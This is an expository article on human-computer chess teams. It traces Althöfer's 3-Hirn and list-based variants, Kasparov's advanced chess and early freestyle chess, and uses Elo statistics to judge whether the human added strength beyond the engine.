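# Human-computer teams in chess: choosing between two engines, advanced chess and freestyle chess

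## What is a human-computer team in chess?

A human-computer team in chess is at least one person and at least one chess program playing the same side of a game. The program, or engine, calculates variations and proposes moves. The person chooses which move to play, within limits that depend on the form of the game. Players call such a team a centaur, after the half-human creature of Greek myth.

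Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, suggested this kind of "consultation chess" in 1972. In 1985 Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician and tournament player, tried a strict version in which two chess computers each proposed a move and he played one of the two. In 1998 the grandmasters Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played each other in León, Spain, each with an engine to consult. Kasparov named this form of the game advanced chess. Freestyle chess tournaments, in which a team could use any people and programs, followed in 2004.

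Chess is useful for studying human-computer teams because every game ends in a result, and the rating system turns results into a measure of strength. Researchers can therefore test whether a team plays better than its engine would alone. This requires care in interpreting the engine's output and in drawing conclusions from a few games.

### What an engine does

An engine searches through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. The FAQ for Stockfish, a free engine that ranks among the strongest, describes the basic procedure. The program tries every move, then every reply, and scores each resulting position. It picks the move that leaves it with the highest score after the opponent's best reply. Suppose one move allows replies worth +3 or −1, and another allows replies worth +0.5 or +0.3. The opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −1 and the second with the reply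 worth +0.3, so the program picks the second move. The program repeats this procedure, called minimax search, one half-move deeper each time until it has to move.

Searching every line of play soon becomes impossible. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and middlegame positions usually offer more, so even a program that evaluates millions of positions a second would get no deeper than eight or perhaps ten half-moves. Engines get further by dropping branches that look poor, searching doubtful ones less deeply and following important ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. Stockfish 15.1 considers on average only about 1.5 moves per half-move at depth 50. Its developers acknowledge that, as a result, it can miss a short checkmate that a plain search would have found. Engines that select branches differently may also choose different moves. Levene and Bar-Ilan had anecdotal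 evidence that two engines disagree in many positions, and set out to measure the difference with the programs Fritz 8 and Junior 9.

Engines traditionally give the evaluation in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A value of +1.00, or 100 centipawns, used to mean an advantage of about one pawn. Stockfish's developers have since tied the scale to results, so that +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, while 0.00 means an almost certain draw. Other engines use other scales. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that the Stockfish versions of the time gave values about 1.5 times as large as most programs did. An evaluation of +0.60 from Stockfish therefore probably meant the same advantage as +0.40 from a rival engine.

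In normal play an engine outputs a single preferred move. Many engines also have a k-best mode, which lists the k highest-rated moves, typically two or three. Althöfer (2019) points out in *Visualisations of Candidate Moves in Game Tree Search* that "best" means best by that program's own evaluation. The list gives a person alternatives, but if the program misjudges a type of position, the same misjudgment affects every move on it. Althöfer (1997) observed that the listed moves are sometimes so similar that they offer no choice between plans, and suggested a way to filter out near-duplicates.

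Listing more moves also takes computing effort away from the best one. Stockfish's developers advise users who want the strongest move to ask for only one line. One line is also the default in the standard protocol between engines and the programs that display their analysis, according to the specification elcabesa quotes in *UCI multiPV specification question*. A person who picks from a list must therefore first make up for the strength the engine lost in producing it.

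### Elo ratings and the error in a short match

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, whose system the world chess federation FIDE adopted in 1970. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If a player leads an opponent by d rating points, then

**expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) calculate the expected score for a 200-point rating lead. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or 76%. This is the expected share of the points, not the chance of winning. Over 100 games, a player could score 76% with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and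 a 400-point lead gives 91%.

Regan and colleagues put ordinary club players at ratings of 1200 to 1800, masters at 2200 to 2500 and grandmasters from 2500 to above 2800. Engines on today's rating lists exceed 3600, but those ratings are not on the same scale as human ones. A rating has meaning only relative to a pool of opponents, and engine ratings now come almost entirely from games against other engines. Stockfish's developers consider it nearly impossible to place their program on the human scale, because a person would first have to score at least a handful of draws and wins against it.

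Playing White is also an advantage. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) analysed some 7.7 million rated games and found that White was worth about 19 rating points in games with an average rating of 1800, and 36 points at an average of 2400. A side that had White more often in a match would therefore have a slight advantage. Over the same rating range, draws rose from 22% to 40% of games.

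All this matters because human-computer teams have not played thousands of games. Many of their matches were short, and a short match is weak evidence of strength. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, gives the standard deviation of a performance rating as 106.9 points after seven games and 94.3 after nine. These figures follow the formula 283/√n, where n is the number of games, so the standard deviation after eight games is about 100 points.

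A formula that accounts for draws gives a similar result. Kai Laskos posted it in reply to Farina in *Estimating ELO difference*, a discussion among engine programmers. Two standard errors equal 695 × √(4s(1 − s) − r) / √n, where s is the share of points scored, r is the share of games drawn and n is the number of games. For an even match of eight games, one standard error is then 123 Elo points if no games are drawn and 100 if a third are.

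A team that wins an eight-game match by 5 to 3 has scored 62.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 89 rating points. Two standard errors either side of that estimate gives a range from about 110 points worse than the opponent to about 290 points better. If the sides were equal and no game ended in a draw, the team would still win at least five games in 36% of such matches. A team with a true lead of 200 points would fail to win about one match in ten.

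Elo regarded any rating from fewer than 30 games as provisional. Halving the error in a rating takes four times as many games, so engine developers, who often want to detect very small improvements, typically need tens of thousands of games.

### How much the person may decide

The arrangements differ most in how much freedom they leave the person. Althöfer's original version, which he called 3-Hirn (German for "three-brain"), left very little. Althöfer (1985), in *The "Dreihirn"*, wrote that he had noticed chess computers moving aimlessly when an opponent simply waited. In a 1984 match, for example, David Levy, a Scottish international master, kept the positions closed against the program Cray Blitz until it weakened its own position. Althöfer thought a person might supply the missing plan while the machines handled tactics. He modelled the division of labour on architecture, where several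 firms submit designs for a stadium and a jury picks one.

Under Althöfer's rules, the person, whom he called the coordinator, entered the position into both machines and waited for their moves. If the moves differed, he chose which one to play. If they were the same, he had to play that move. Althöfer chose the Mephisto II and Mephisto III partly because their programs were different enough to produce different moves often. In the one game he published move by move, the machines gave the same move 12 times out of 33, so he chose between them on the other 21. He also influenced how long the machines ran, giving them more time in tactically difficult positions and stopping them early in quiet ones, without looking at their candidate moves.

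In the 1985 article, Althöfer already wished for a chess computer that would offer several candidate moves. Commercial programs later gained a k-best mode, which lists the program's k highest-rated moves. In 1996 he used it to play as "Double-Fritz with Boss", choosing between the top two moves of a single program, Fritz 4. Althöfer (1998) then described List-3-Hirn, in which two engines each list their k best moves and the person chooses from both lists. This gave the person more moves to choose from, but they still could not play a move that neither engine had listed.

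In advanced chess, each player consults an engine and may then play any legal move, including one that the engine rates badly. In freestyle chess, a team captain may draw on other players, books, databases and as many programs as the team can run. Much of the work is deciding which source to consult, and for how long, before time runs out. Althöfer (2015) says in *Intelligent Game Play by Robots* that he and his student Timo Klaustermeyer introduced freestyle chess.

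| What the person may decide | Arrangement | What the computers supply | First appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two engines' moves to play, when they differ | 3-Hirn | One move from each engine | 1985 |
| Which listed move to play | Double-Fritz with Boss | The two best moves of one engine | 1996 |
| Which listed move to play | List-3-Hirn | The k best moves of each of two engines | 1998 (publication) |
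| Any legal move | Advanced chess | Analysis on request | 1998 |
| Any legal move, and which helpers to use | Freestyle chess | Anything the team chooses to run | 2004 |

The more freedom the human has, the more they can help or harm the team's play. A 3-Hirn coordinator who doesn't understand the position can at worst choose the weaker of two engine moves, whereas an advanced-chess player can overrule the engine and lose the queen. Arrangements that restrict the human more are also easier to study, because each decision is a choice between known alternatives that someone can check afterwards.

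### Two comparisons to keep apart

One can compare a team with the person playing alone or with the best engine playing alone. Suppose a club player rated 1900 works with an engine rated 2600 on the same scale, and the pair performs at 2550. The team is 650 points stronger than the player alone, which gives it an expected score of 98% against the player. But it is 50 points weaker than the engine alone, so the player would have done better to accept the engine's first proposal on every move.

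Almost anyone plays better by copying the moves of a much stronger engine, so a team's gain over the person alone mostly reflects the engine's strength. Only a comparison with the engine playing alone, with the same hardware and thinking time as it had in the team, can show that the person adds something. If the team uses two engines, the comparison should be with the stronger one. Synergy is a slightly stricter standard, which requires the team to do better than its best member. If a grandmaster is stronger than the engine, the team must outperform the grandmaster as well.

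Games against outside opponents do not by themselves show whether a team is stronger than its engine. In Althöfer's first 3-Hirn tournament, the team played eight club players, but his article gives no scores for either Mephisto alone against the same people. Ratings allow a comparison without common opponents, but they have errors of their own. If the team and the engine each have a rating from eight separate games, the standard error of the difference is about 141 points. That is large even compared with Althöfer's later estimate that 3-Hirn was worth 200 extra rating points, and it is far too large to detect the 50-point loss in the example above. Direct games between the team and the engine would work better, though by Elo's rule it would take about 128 games for a 50-point difference to equal two standard errors.

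Regan and colleagues used an engine to grade moves, so they did not need head-to-head games. They estimated ratings from the quality of play in freestyle finals of 2007–08 and in games between leading engines of the same period, and the teams had the higher estimated ratings. This method uses thousands of moves, whereas a match provides only a few results, but it depends on the grading engine correctly evaluating the good moves that teams find.

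## What happened when a person chose between the moves of two engines?

Althöfer at first wanted a program to choose between the machines' moves, with no person in the team. He had played tournament chess for ten years and would have liked to write a chess program, but he expected that any program he wrote alone would be mediocre. Levy's wins against Cray Blitz suggested that he could instead take existing machines and add the plan they lacked, with a jury choosing between their proposals as in an architects' competition. The jury was to be a "control unit", a program that applied fixed criteria. In 1985 he could not yet say what those criteria should be, so he took the job himself as a stopgap.

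Althöfer hoped the engines would propose only moves that dealt with every short-term threat and that the opponent could not immediately refute. Either move would then be safe, and the coordinator could pick the one that better suited a long-term plan.

Althöfer could play only moves that the machines proposed, and when they agreed on a move he had to play it, even if he thought it was a mistake. He could still influence their proposals by controlling how long they calculated. In later games he also decided whether they kept calculating while the opponent was thinking, a feature that chess programmers call permanent brain.

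The coordinator must play any move that both programs propose, and so has a choice only when they differ. After 12 years of such games, Althöfer estimated that two programs of equal strength propose different moves in about 40% of positions, which gives the coordinator about 16 choices in a 40-move game.

### Twenty games against club players

Althöfer tested the 3-Hirn in a private tournament against eight members of chess clubs in Lippe, a small region of north-western Germany. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves and another hour for every 20 moves after that. Every opponent played two games, and those with the best scores then played two more. Althöfer offered prize money so that they would play at full strength. The 3-Hirn won 7 of the 20 games and lost the other 13.

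Whenever he had a choice, Althöfer took the sharper move, the one that led to more tactical and riskier play. He thought this was one reason the games were so exciting, and it probably helps explain why none was drawn. It was an odd habit for someone whose job was to supply strategy, because in sharp positions the result depends mostly on calculation. He relied on the machines for calculation, and they were weak. Both Mephistos had ratings of about 1500 from the SSDF, a Swedish association that ranked chess computers.

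The team's score of 7 out of 20 was good considering the opposition. In a list of 3-Hirn results up to 1996, Whittington (1996), in *AEGON news 2*, put the team's 1985 rating at 1720. By the Elo formula, a 35% score corresponds to a rating 108 points below the opponents' average, so the club players must have averaged about 1830. A Mephisto rated 1500 would be expected to score only 2.6 points in 20 games against them. The last four games were also harder because they were against the players who had already done best against the team.

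Althöfer, however, was a good club player with a rating between 1900 and 1950. Playing alone, he could have expected 12 or 13 points from the same 20 games. The team was about 220 rating points stronger than either machine but about 200 weaker than Althöfer himself, so there was no synergy in 1985.

### The game against Axel Boldt

Nobody can now check Althöfer's choices in many of the 3-Hirn games, because he often didn't record which machine had proposed which move. He was too busy operating two machines by hand and taking back the moves he rejected. But for the last game of the 1985 tournament, against Axel Boldt, he published both machines' proposals for all 33 of White's moves.

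The two machines proposed different moves 21 times. He chose Mephisto II's move 13 times and Mephisto III's 8 times. He described Mephisto II as rather solid and Mephisto III as very speculative, so the sharper move did not always come from the more speculative machine.

After the opening the 3-Hirn, playing White, was two pawns up and had a winning position, but Black had a strong counterattack against g2, a square next to White's king. At move 25 White could have won directly with Rae1, moving the rook from a1 to the e-file, where Black's king still stood. Neither machine proposed it, so under the rules Althöfer could not have played it even if he had seen it. Mephisto II proposed capturing a pawn on h6 with the queen, and Mephisto III proposed a knight check on f6. Althöfer took the pawn.

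Three moves later the machines proposed different moves again. Mephisto III proposed Qh4, bringing the queen back towards the defence, and Althöfer judged afterwards that the position would then have been unclear. He played Mephisto II's move instead, Nac4, moving a knight from a5 to c4. Black captured the knight with his queen, a sacrifice that threatened checkmate on g2, and Althöfer admitted that he had completely missed it. On each of the next two moves Mephisto II proposed taking the queen. He played Mephisto III's move both times, but it was too late to stop the attack, and he resigned after move 33.

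The mistake at move 25 happened because neither engine proposed the winning move, so even a world champion in Althöfer's place could not have played it. One remedy is to have each engine list several moves, as Althöfer did in a later form of the experiment.

At move 28 the coordinator turned down a better move. But Mephisto II had also failed, by proposing a move that allowed a decisive sacrifice, the kind of error the machines were there to prevent. If the coordinator cannot rely on both proposals being tactically safe, he has to check the tactics himself, which is the work he had hoped to leave to the machines.

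### Results from 1985 to 1995

Althöfer repeated the experiment with better machines as they came on the market. The table gives Whittington's figures, with two calculated columns added, one for the team's gain over the better of the two engines and one for the standard error of the team's rating by Elo's rule, 283/√n.

| Year | Engine ratings | Opponents, as Whittington lists them | Games | Team rating | Gain over better engine | Standard error |
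|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500, 1500 | Club players | 20 | 1720 | 220 | 63 |
| 1987 | 1800, 1800 | Strong club players | 20 | 2100 | 300 | 63 |
| 1989 | 1960, 2090 | An international master rated 2400 | 8 | 2250 | 160 | 100 |
| 1992 | 2230, 2260 | International masters, FIDE masters and computers | 25 | 2500 | 240 | 57 |
| 1993 | 2250, 2260 | Humans at the AEGON tournament | 6 | 2400 | 140 | 116 |
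| 1994 | 2230, 2260 | Humans at the Clodra tournament | 6 | 2550 | 290 | 116 |
| 1995 | 2450, 2390 | Grandmaster Christopher Lutz, rated 2575 | 8 | 2525 | 75 | 100 |

The team was stronger than its better engine in every year, and from 1987 it was also stronger than Althöfer. In 1987 it was 300 points stronger than the better engine but only 150 to 200 points stronger than Althöfer, who was still better than his machines. From 1989 the better engine was the best member of the team, so the team's gain over it measures synergy directly.

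The 25 games listed for 1992 probably include a ten-game match in May of that year against Zugzwang, a program that Rainer Feldmann and Peter Mysliwietz developed at Paderborn University. Zugzwang ran on 256 processors at once and was a serious opponent. According to the Game-AI Forum, it scored four points from five games at Madrid later that year. The 3-Hirn won the match 7.5 to 2.5, with seven wins, one draw and two losses, in three exhausting days.

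In an online account of the match, Althöfer wrote that he had tried to choose openings and moves that kept tactics out of the games. This was the opposite of his policy in 1985, and much the same as Levy's method against Cray Blitz. Althöfer's approach worked in most of the games, and he outplayed Zugzwang strategically in them. In one of the two losses he could not keep the position closed. He thought his thirteenth move, which opened the centre, was probably a big blunder. By move 22 he was fairly sure he would lose, because Zugzwang was much stronger in tactics than his machines.

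A 75% score corresponds to a lead of about 190 rating points over Zugzwang, with a standard error of about 90. Part of that lead came from the weakness of computers of the time in closed positions, which a human master would have handled better. The match is therefore better evidence of how much a plan helps against a computer than of the team's overall strength.

Whittington's 1994 entry for Clodra lists six games against humans, which does not match Althöfer's own account. Althöfer described a seven-round tournament in which the other entrants were three people and eight programs. Unless the team met the same person more than once, it played at most three games against people, so at least half of its games were against programs. The rating of 2550 therefore combines results against two very different kinds of opponent.

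One Clodra game is a good example of what the coordinator was supposed to contribute. In the third round the 3-Hirn got a very bad position against Schach 3.0, an amateur program, and Althöfer believed that most chess computers would have lost it. He chose two quiet moves of the pawn in front of his king, h3 at move 30 and h4 at move 35, to start a plan for counterplay. The neighbouring pawn then joined the advance. The plan needed a mistake from Black, but it created a chance for one. At move 42 Black retreated a knight to the wrong square, and from there, Althöfer wrote, any average program could have won for White.

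The AEGON tournaments were annual events in the Netherlands where people played against computers. In 1993 the 3-Hirn entered on the computers' side and achieved a performance rating of 2400. Whittington's list also includes AEGON 1996, with six games and engines rated 2370 each, but has question marks in place of the team's rating. Whittington thought Althöfer had used M-Chess and Genius. Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, another programmer, replied that the second program was Rebel and that both had run on slow notebook computers. Althöfer confirmed that he had used M-Chess and Rebel, and said the tournament had gone terribly for him.

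He explained this by how he chose moves. He looked at the engines' evaluations and predicted lines of play, but he had not practised with this pair and could not make sense of the numbers M-Chess produced. He therefore preferred programs with reliable evaluations that he could compare, and he thought it important to test a program intensively before using it in a 3-Hirn.

The strongest opponent in the table is Christopher Lutz, the German champion of 1995. He was also the opponent least likely to be surprised by how computers play. He had written two chess programs, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Christopher Lutz*. The team lost narrowly, scoring 3.5 out of 8, which fits a team rating of 2525 against Lutz's 2575. An engine rated 2450 would have been expected to score 2.6 points, so having Althöfer choose the moves gained less than one point in this match. If one lost game had been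 a win, the gain would have more than doubled, and if one drawn game had been a loss, most of it would have disappeared.

### How large was the gain?

Whittington concluded that the 3-Hirn, with a coordinator rated 1950, added around 200 to 300 rating points, though he warned about small samples. He compared the team with the average of its two engines, which is a slightly easier standard than the better engine. Weighted by the number of games, the gain up to 1995 averages 238 points over the mean of the two engines and 224 over the better one. Althöfer settled on an estimate of 200 points.

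The samples for individual years are small. In 1989, 1993 and 1995 the gain was less than two standard errors, so none of those results would be convincing alone. The smallest gain came with the strongest engines, but random error of this size could easily produce the differences between the years, so the results don't show that the gain shrank as engines improved.

Taken together, the 93 games are much better evidence. The standard error of a rating from 93 games is about 29 points, so two standard errors either side of the average gain of 224 gives a range of roughly 165 to 283. This calculation assumes that the engines' ratings are exact and that the true gain was the same throughout. Even so, luck can't plausibly explain the whole effect, though a gain of 300 points over the better engine looks too high.

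Playing more games would not correct an error in the rating scales. The two Mephistos' ratings came from a list for chess computers and the club players' ratings came from games between people, so they may not have been on the same scale. If the computer list was 100 points too low compared with the human ratings, the team's true gain over the engines was 100 points smaller than it appeared in every game against people. The effect is harder to judge because the team played club players in one year, both masters and machines in another, and a single grandmaster in a third.

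By the end of 1996 Althöfer had coordinated a 3-Hirn in about 130 games under tournament conditions, but the rated entries in the table also cover only 93 of them. If the other 37 or so went worse than average, as AEGON 1996 apparently did, the table overstates the team's gain. Even if those games had shown no gain over the better engine, the average gain over all 130 would be about 160 points.

The gain could have come from the person's choices or simply from having two engines. Althöfer tested this in 1988 by letting a coin choose between the moves of two chess computers, Rebel 5 and Novag Forte A. The coin-flipping team drew 8–8 against Rebel 5 alone and beat Forte A 8.5–7.5. Over the 32 games, the team's lead was about 11 rating points, with a standard error of 50. Althöfer had expected random switching to weaken play. It did not noticeably do so, but it also did not produce a gain anywhere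 near 200 points.

This makes it likely that Althöfer was responsible for most of the gain, but he did more than choose moves. He also selected the engines and decided how long they ran. Knowing when to spend more time on a position can help even a player who then picks moves at random. The results don't show how much each of these contributed.

Nearly all the evidence comes from one coordinator, Ingo Althöfer, who also invented the 3-Hirn. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Ingo Althöfer* lists a series of his reports on it, including a first article in 1985 and an interim report in 1993. He also self-published a 348-page book, *13 Jahre 3-Hirn* (1998). One independent account is Lutz's report on the 1995 match in the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. There is no sign that Althöfer exaggerated his results. He published a losing score in his first article and chose one of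 the defeats as its illustration. But he wanted the idea to work, and he had no independent observer to decide which games counted.

Althöfer's experience is a bigger obstacle to generalising from his results. He credited his grandmaster-level results to his knowledge of chess computers and their operating modes. Another player rated 1950, using two unfamiliar programs, might have had many more tournaments like AEGON 1996.

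In the first article, Althöfer suggested a match between two teams with the same pair of engines and different coordinators, to compare the chess understanding of two people. Both teams would receive proposals of the same quality, so over enough games any difference in the score would have to come from the coordinators. If a coin had replaced one coordinator, the same match could have measured what a person's choices add, without needing ratings.

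## Does it help to give the person a list of moves from each engine?

A 3-Hirn coordinator had no choice when the two programs proposed the same move, and could never play a move that neither program ranked first. A k-best mode, in which a program lists its k best moves, could remove both limits.

### One engine, two moves

In Double-Fritz with Boss (1996), Fritz 4 listed its two best moves and Althöfer, the boss, played one of them. He needed only one program, and he had a choice on almost every move. But he had more chances to make a mistake, because he could play Fritz's second move even when the first was the only good one.

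The team beat the grandmaster Gennady Timoshchenko. Althöfer reported on the match in the ICCA Journal article *A Symbiosis of Man and Machine Beats Grandmaster Timoshchenko*.

Asking for a second move makes the engine somewhat weaker. An engine that only needs to find the best move can drop a move as soon as it has shown that the move is worse than its best one, but to rank a second move it must also work out how good that move is.

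In March 1999, Althöfer played a four-game match in Santiago against Rodrigo Vasquez, an international master rated 2433 and the number two in Chile. Fritz 5 listed two or three moves and Althöfer chose one. On the Computer Chess Club, an online forum, Uri Blass objected that Fritz might overlook a better third move because listing two moves slowed its search. During the match, Althöfer (1999) agreed in *Re: Multi-Fritz with Boss versus IM R. Vasquez* that this would happen in some positions.

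Blass suggested asking Fritz for one move, and for a second only if Althöfer disliked the first. The engine would then keep its full strength whenever the person was satisfied. But the person would have to sense a problem with a move before seeing an alternative. Althöfer encouraged Blass to try it and report his findings.

### When the second move is a near copy of the first

A second move is useful only if it leads to a different kind of position. Members of the same forum later revived Althöfer's design in *Double Stockfish with CCC as Boss vs. Houdini 3 Match*. Stockfish suggested two moves, and the members voted for one to play against another engine, Houdini 3. In the starting position, Stockfish's first choice was to move the king from c1 to b1, evaluated at +0.08, and its second was the pawn move h3, evaluated at 0.00.

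Stockfish's predicted lines after these two moves overlap. After h3, White makes the same king move two moves later, and in both lines White then advances a pawn to g4. The second line also includes a pawn exchange in the centre, so the options did differ, but much of the choice was about the order in which to play the same moves.

Andrew Case, a team member, would probably have played g4 at once because the opponent was a program. The rules did not allow it, although the move appeared later in both of Stockfish's lines. Case argued that people with computer help should be free to suggest their own moves. The organiser, who posted as mwyoung, replied that he wanted to test only Althöfer's procedure. He used Althöfer's estimate of a 200-point gain to rate the team at 3381, against Houdini's 3286. A 95-point lead gives an expected score of only 63%, so one game could not test the estimate.

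Althöfer described the problem in 1997 as a failure to discriminate between plans. He proposed measuring how similar the suggested moves are and removing any that are too close to another. He wrote that near copies occur "sometimes", so the filter would matter only in some positions.

### How long should the list be?

Oskar Cordel, a German master who died in 1913, believed that every chess position has either a single best move or three moves of roughly equal value. This claim bears on the choice between two moves and three. Althöfer (2009), in *Gedanken zum 3-Züge-Gesetz von Oskar Cordel*, pointed out that it cannot always be true, since a player sometimes has exactly two moves that give immediate checkmate. But he thought that positions with exactly two best moves are relatively rare.

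His evidence came from endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely. Eiko Bleicher counted the winning moves in each position. With king and queen against king and rook, and the queen's side to move, he found:

| Number of winning moves | Positions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 36,782 | 3.3% |
| Exactly two | 21,565 | 1.9% |
| Three or more | 1,066,415 | 94.8% |

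Bleicher counted the winning and drawing moves for each side in the endgame of rook against three pawns. In all four counts, positions with exactly two such moves were again the rarest case.

If middlegames are similar, a list of two moves is too long when there is only one good move, because the second can only mislead the player, and usually too short when there are several, because there are then usually at least three.

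Bleicher's figures also suggest that quality drops less from the second-best move to the third than from the best to the second-best. In the queen endgame, the best move won on average 4.8 moves sooner than the second-best, while the second-best won only 2.4 moves sooner than the third. Althöfer did not find this surprising, because if one draws more than three random numbers from the same normal distribution and sorts them, the expected gap between the largest and the second largest is also wider than the gap between the second and third largest.

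These figures are only a rough guide to middlegames. In a solved endgame, the order of the moves is exact, and choosing a slower win doesn't change the result. In a middlegame, the order depends on the engine's evaluation, and the second move on the list may lose.

### Two engines, each with a list

List-3-Hirn combined the two earlier designs. Each engine listed three moves, so Althöfer had between three and six different moves to choose from. If one engine misjudged a type of position, the other might still list something better.

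In 1997 Althöfer used this design, with two commercial programs, in an eight-game match against Artur Yusupov, a grandmaster and former world championship candidate. The team won 5–3, according to Althöfer (1998). That margin is too small over eight games to show that the team was stronger.

The team scored 1.5 points more than the 3-Hirn had in its narrow loss to Christopher Lutz two years earlier, but this difference can't show how much the lists contributed. It is small, the opponent and the form of the game had changed, and engines had improved.

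The games against Yusupov were shuffle chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random arrangement. Players cannot rely on memorised openings, and an engine cannot use its stored library of opening moves. Althöfer later wrote that top-level play requires hard preparation in normal chess but not in shuffle chess, and gave the win over Yusupov as his example. An amateur with two engines could thus play a grandmaster without first matching years of opening study. The match is therefore weaker evidence of how the team would have done in ordinary chess, where Yusupov could have used his opening knowledge.

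In the Santiago match, Althöfer faced the problems of opening preparation that the shuffle had spared him. The match was unplanned, and the idea came up when he and Vasquez met at a dining table. Althöfer relied on two opening collections from the end of 1997, which he afterwards called "nonsense". Vasquez borrowed Althöfer's book on the 3-Hirn for a night and played through the games against other masters.

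Althöfer was sure that List-3-Hirn was much stronger than one engine with a boss. He used a single engine in Santiago only because his host, Fernando Villegas, had one PC. He was also sure that Fritz with a boss was stronger than Fritz alone, but nobody had tested this directly. In 1998 the German magazine *Computerschach und Spiele* proposed a match between a human-computer team and an engine playing alone. Althöfer accepted and sent a concrete plan, but the magazine never responded. He expected List-3-Hirn to win by about 6–2, which fits his usual estimate of a 200-point gain.

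### A grandmaster in Jena and a list of 20 moves in Go

In August 2000 Althöfer organised a match at the University of Jena with a different kind of handicap. A grandmaster with a slow computer played against an engine on a fast computer, again at shuffle chess. The grandmaster used his computer as in advanced chess, so he was not limited to a list of moves.

Althöfer (2000) investigated whether such a team could outplay the engine. The match tested whether a grandmaster's judgement could make up for slower calculation. A win for the team would have meant that his help outweighed the faster computer's speed advantage. A loss would have been harder to interpret, because he might still have improved the slower computer's play, but not enough to win.

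Althöfer followed the account of the games with comments and a proposal for future competitions. Neither report's abstract gives the score.

He also applied the idea to Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid of 361 points. The Chessprogramming wiki lists his article *A 20-Choice Experiment in Go for Human+Computer* (2003), but not its result. The person has to choose from 20 moves that a program proposes. A list of 20 would include every legal first move in chess, but fewer than 6% of those in Go.

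Go programs at the time were much weaker than good amateurs, so the list mainly restricted a strong player. In chess, an amateur was using the lists of programs stronger than himself. Having a strong player choose from a weak program's list can test whether the program finds good moves, even if it can't tell which is best. If he does well, the program's main weakness is in ranking its moves, but if he does badly, the list is probably missing the moves he needs.

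A longer list also makes it harder to show the person what the program has calculated about each move. Althöfer's *Visualisations of Candidate Moves in Game Tree Search* describes a display that Magnus Persson designed in 2010 for his Go program Valkyria. Persson marked each candidate with a circle whose size depended on how often the program had examined the move. In the example, the counts ranged from 9 to 1,578. He left out the estimated chances of winning because they were unreliable for moves the program had hardly examined and nearly the same for the best ones. An engine can therefore list a move without having examined it properly.

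Computer help eventually produced strong results in Go. Althöfer (2018), in *Computer-Aided Game Play and Computer Cheating*, reported that the program Valkyria and Gerhard Knop, a player with computer help, had dominated the Go tournaments on the server Little Golem for several years. Players there took about 36 hours per move on average, which gave a person ample time to examine a program's suggestions. Since Valkyria did just as well alone as Knop did with computer help in this account, the results are not evidence that the person added anything.

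### What the person can and cannot correct

Althöfer called the designs with a limited choice "multiple choice systems". *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* defines them as systems in which a person makes the final choice from a small number of computer proposals. The Jena team falls outside this definition because the grandmaster could also play moves of his own.

| Design | What the person can correct | What remains out of reach |
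|---|---|---|
| 3-Hirn | One engine's bad move, if the other proposes a better one | Any move that neither engine ranks first |
| Double-Fritz with Boss | The order of one engine's two best moves | Any move the engine ranks third or lower |
| List-3-Hirn | The order of moves on either list, or one engine's misjudgement if the other lists a better move | Any move missing from both lists |
| Grandmaster with a slow computer | Any engine mistake the grandmaster recognises | Good moves that neither he nor the computer finds |
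| 20-choice Go | The program's ranking of its 20 moves | Any move outside the 20 |

In the game against Boldt, a longer list might have helped Althöfer find the winning rook move. List-3-Hirn would have offered it if either Mephisto had ranked it second or third, though he would still have had to recognise its value. A longer list would not have prevented his mistake three moves later, when he overlooked the queen sacrifice, and it would have given him more moves to check for tactical errors in the same time.

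## How did players do when they could consult engines freely?

Althöfer could play only moves that an engine had proposed. Donald Michie had described a partnership without that restriction thirteen years before Althöfer's first 3-Hirn tournament. Michie's *Programmer's Gambit*, published in *New Scientist* in August 1972, proposed a new kind of "consultation chess", the traditional name for games in which several people on one side discuss their moves. In Michie's version, one of the partners would be a program. The person would pick promising variations by intuition, and the program would calculate them and check the person's plans for hidden flaws.

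Chess programs of the early 1970s were too weak to help a master much. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. Kasparov then suggested that people and computers should play as partners.

### León, 1998 to 2002

Kasparov hoped that advanced chess would be free of blunders and reach a level of play nobody had seen before. He also hoped it would let spectators follow how a grandmaster thinks, so the organisers in León projected the players' computer screens for the audience.

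In June 1998 he played six games there against Topalov. Each player had one hour per game and a computer with the engine Fritz 5 and the database program ChessBase 7. They had agreed to search the database, which held about a million games, only in the third and fourth games. In the other four they could consult only the engine.

The match between Kasparov and Topalov ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov wrote that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month before the match. He thought the engine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Both players could consult an engine that rarely missed a tactical point, so being the better calculator helped less.

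That is plausible, but it rests on ten games. If Kasparov's expected score was the same in both matches, its best estimate is 70%. Counting each game as a win or a loss, the gap between his 100% in one match and 50% in the other is about 1.7 standard errors. Accounting for draws would make the gap somewhat stronger evidence, but chance could still explain much of it. The engine-assisted match also couldn't test whether either man was stronger than Fritz, because both had Fritz and neither played against it.

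León held more advanced chess events in the following years. Viswanathan Anand won in 1999, 2000 and 2001, and Vladimir Kramnik took the title from him in 2002. Both were among the best players in the world, so their games don't show what an amateur could do with the same help.

### Freestyle chess begins

Althöfer and Klaustermeyer's first freestyle tournament was open to anyone and took place on Saturday 7 August 2004 on Playchess, an internet server run by the German software company ChessBase. It was a blitz event, with seven minutes for each side and two extra seconds per move, so players had little time to do more than copy an engine's moves.

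ChessBase's introduction to Nickel's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* (2006) credited Kasparov with proposing this form of chess. Althöfer complained that Kasparov had adopted the term "freestyle chess" and forgotten to mention the people who created it. Kasparov did start advanced chess, but his matches were between two grandmasters with equal equipment. Freestyle chess was a separate step that allowed teams of any size, with any helpers.

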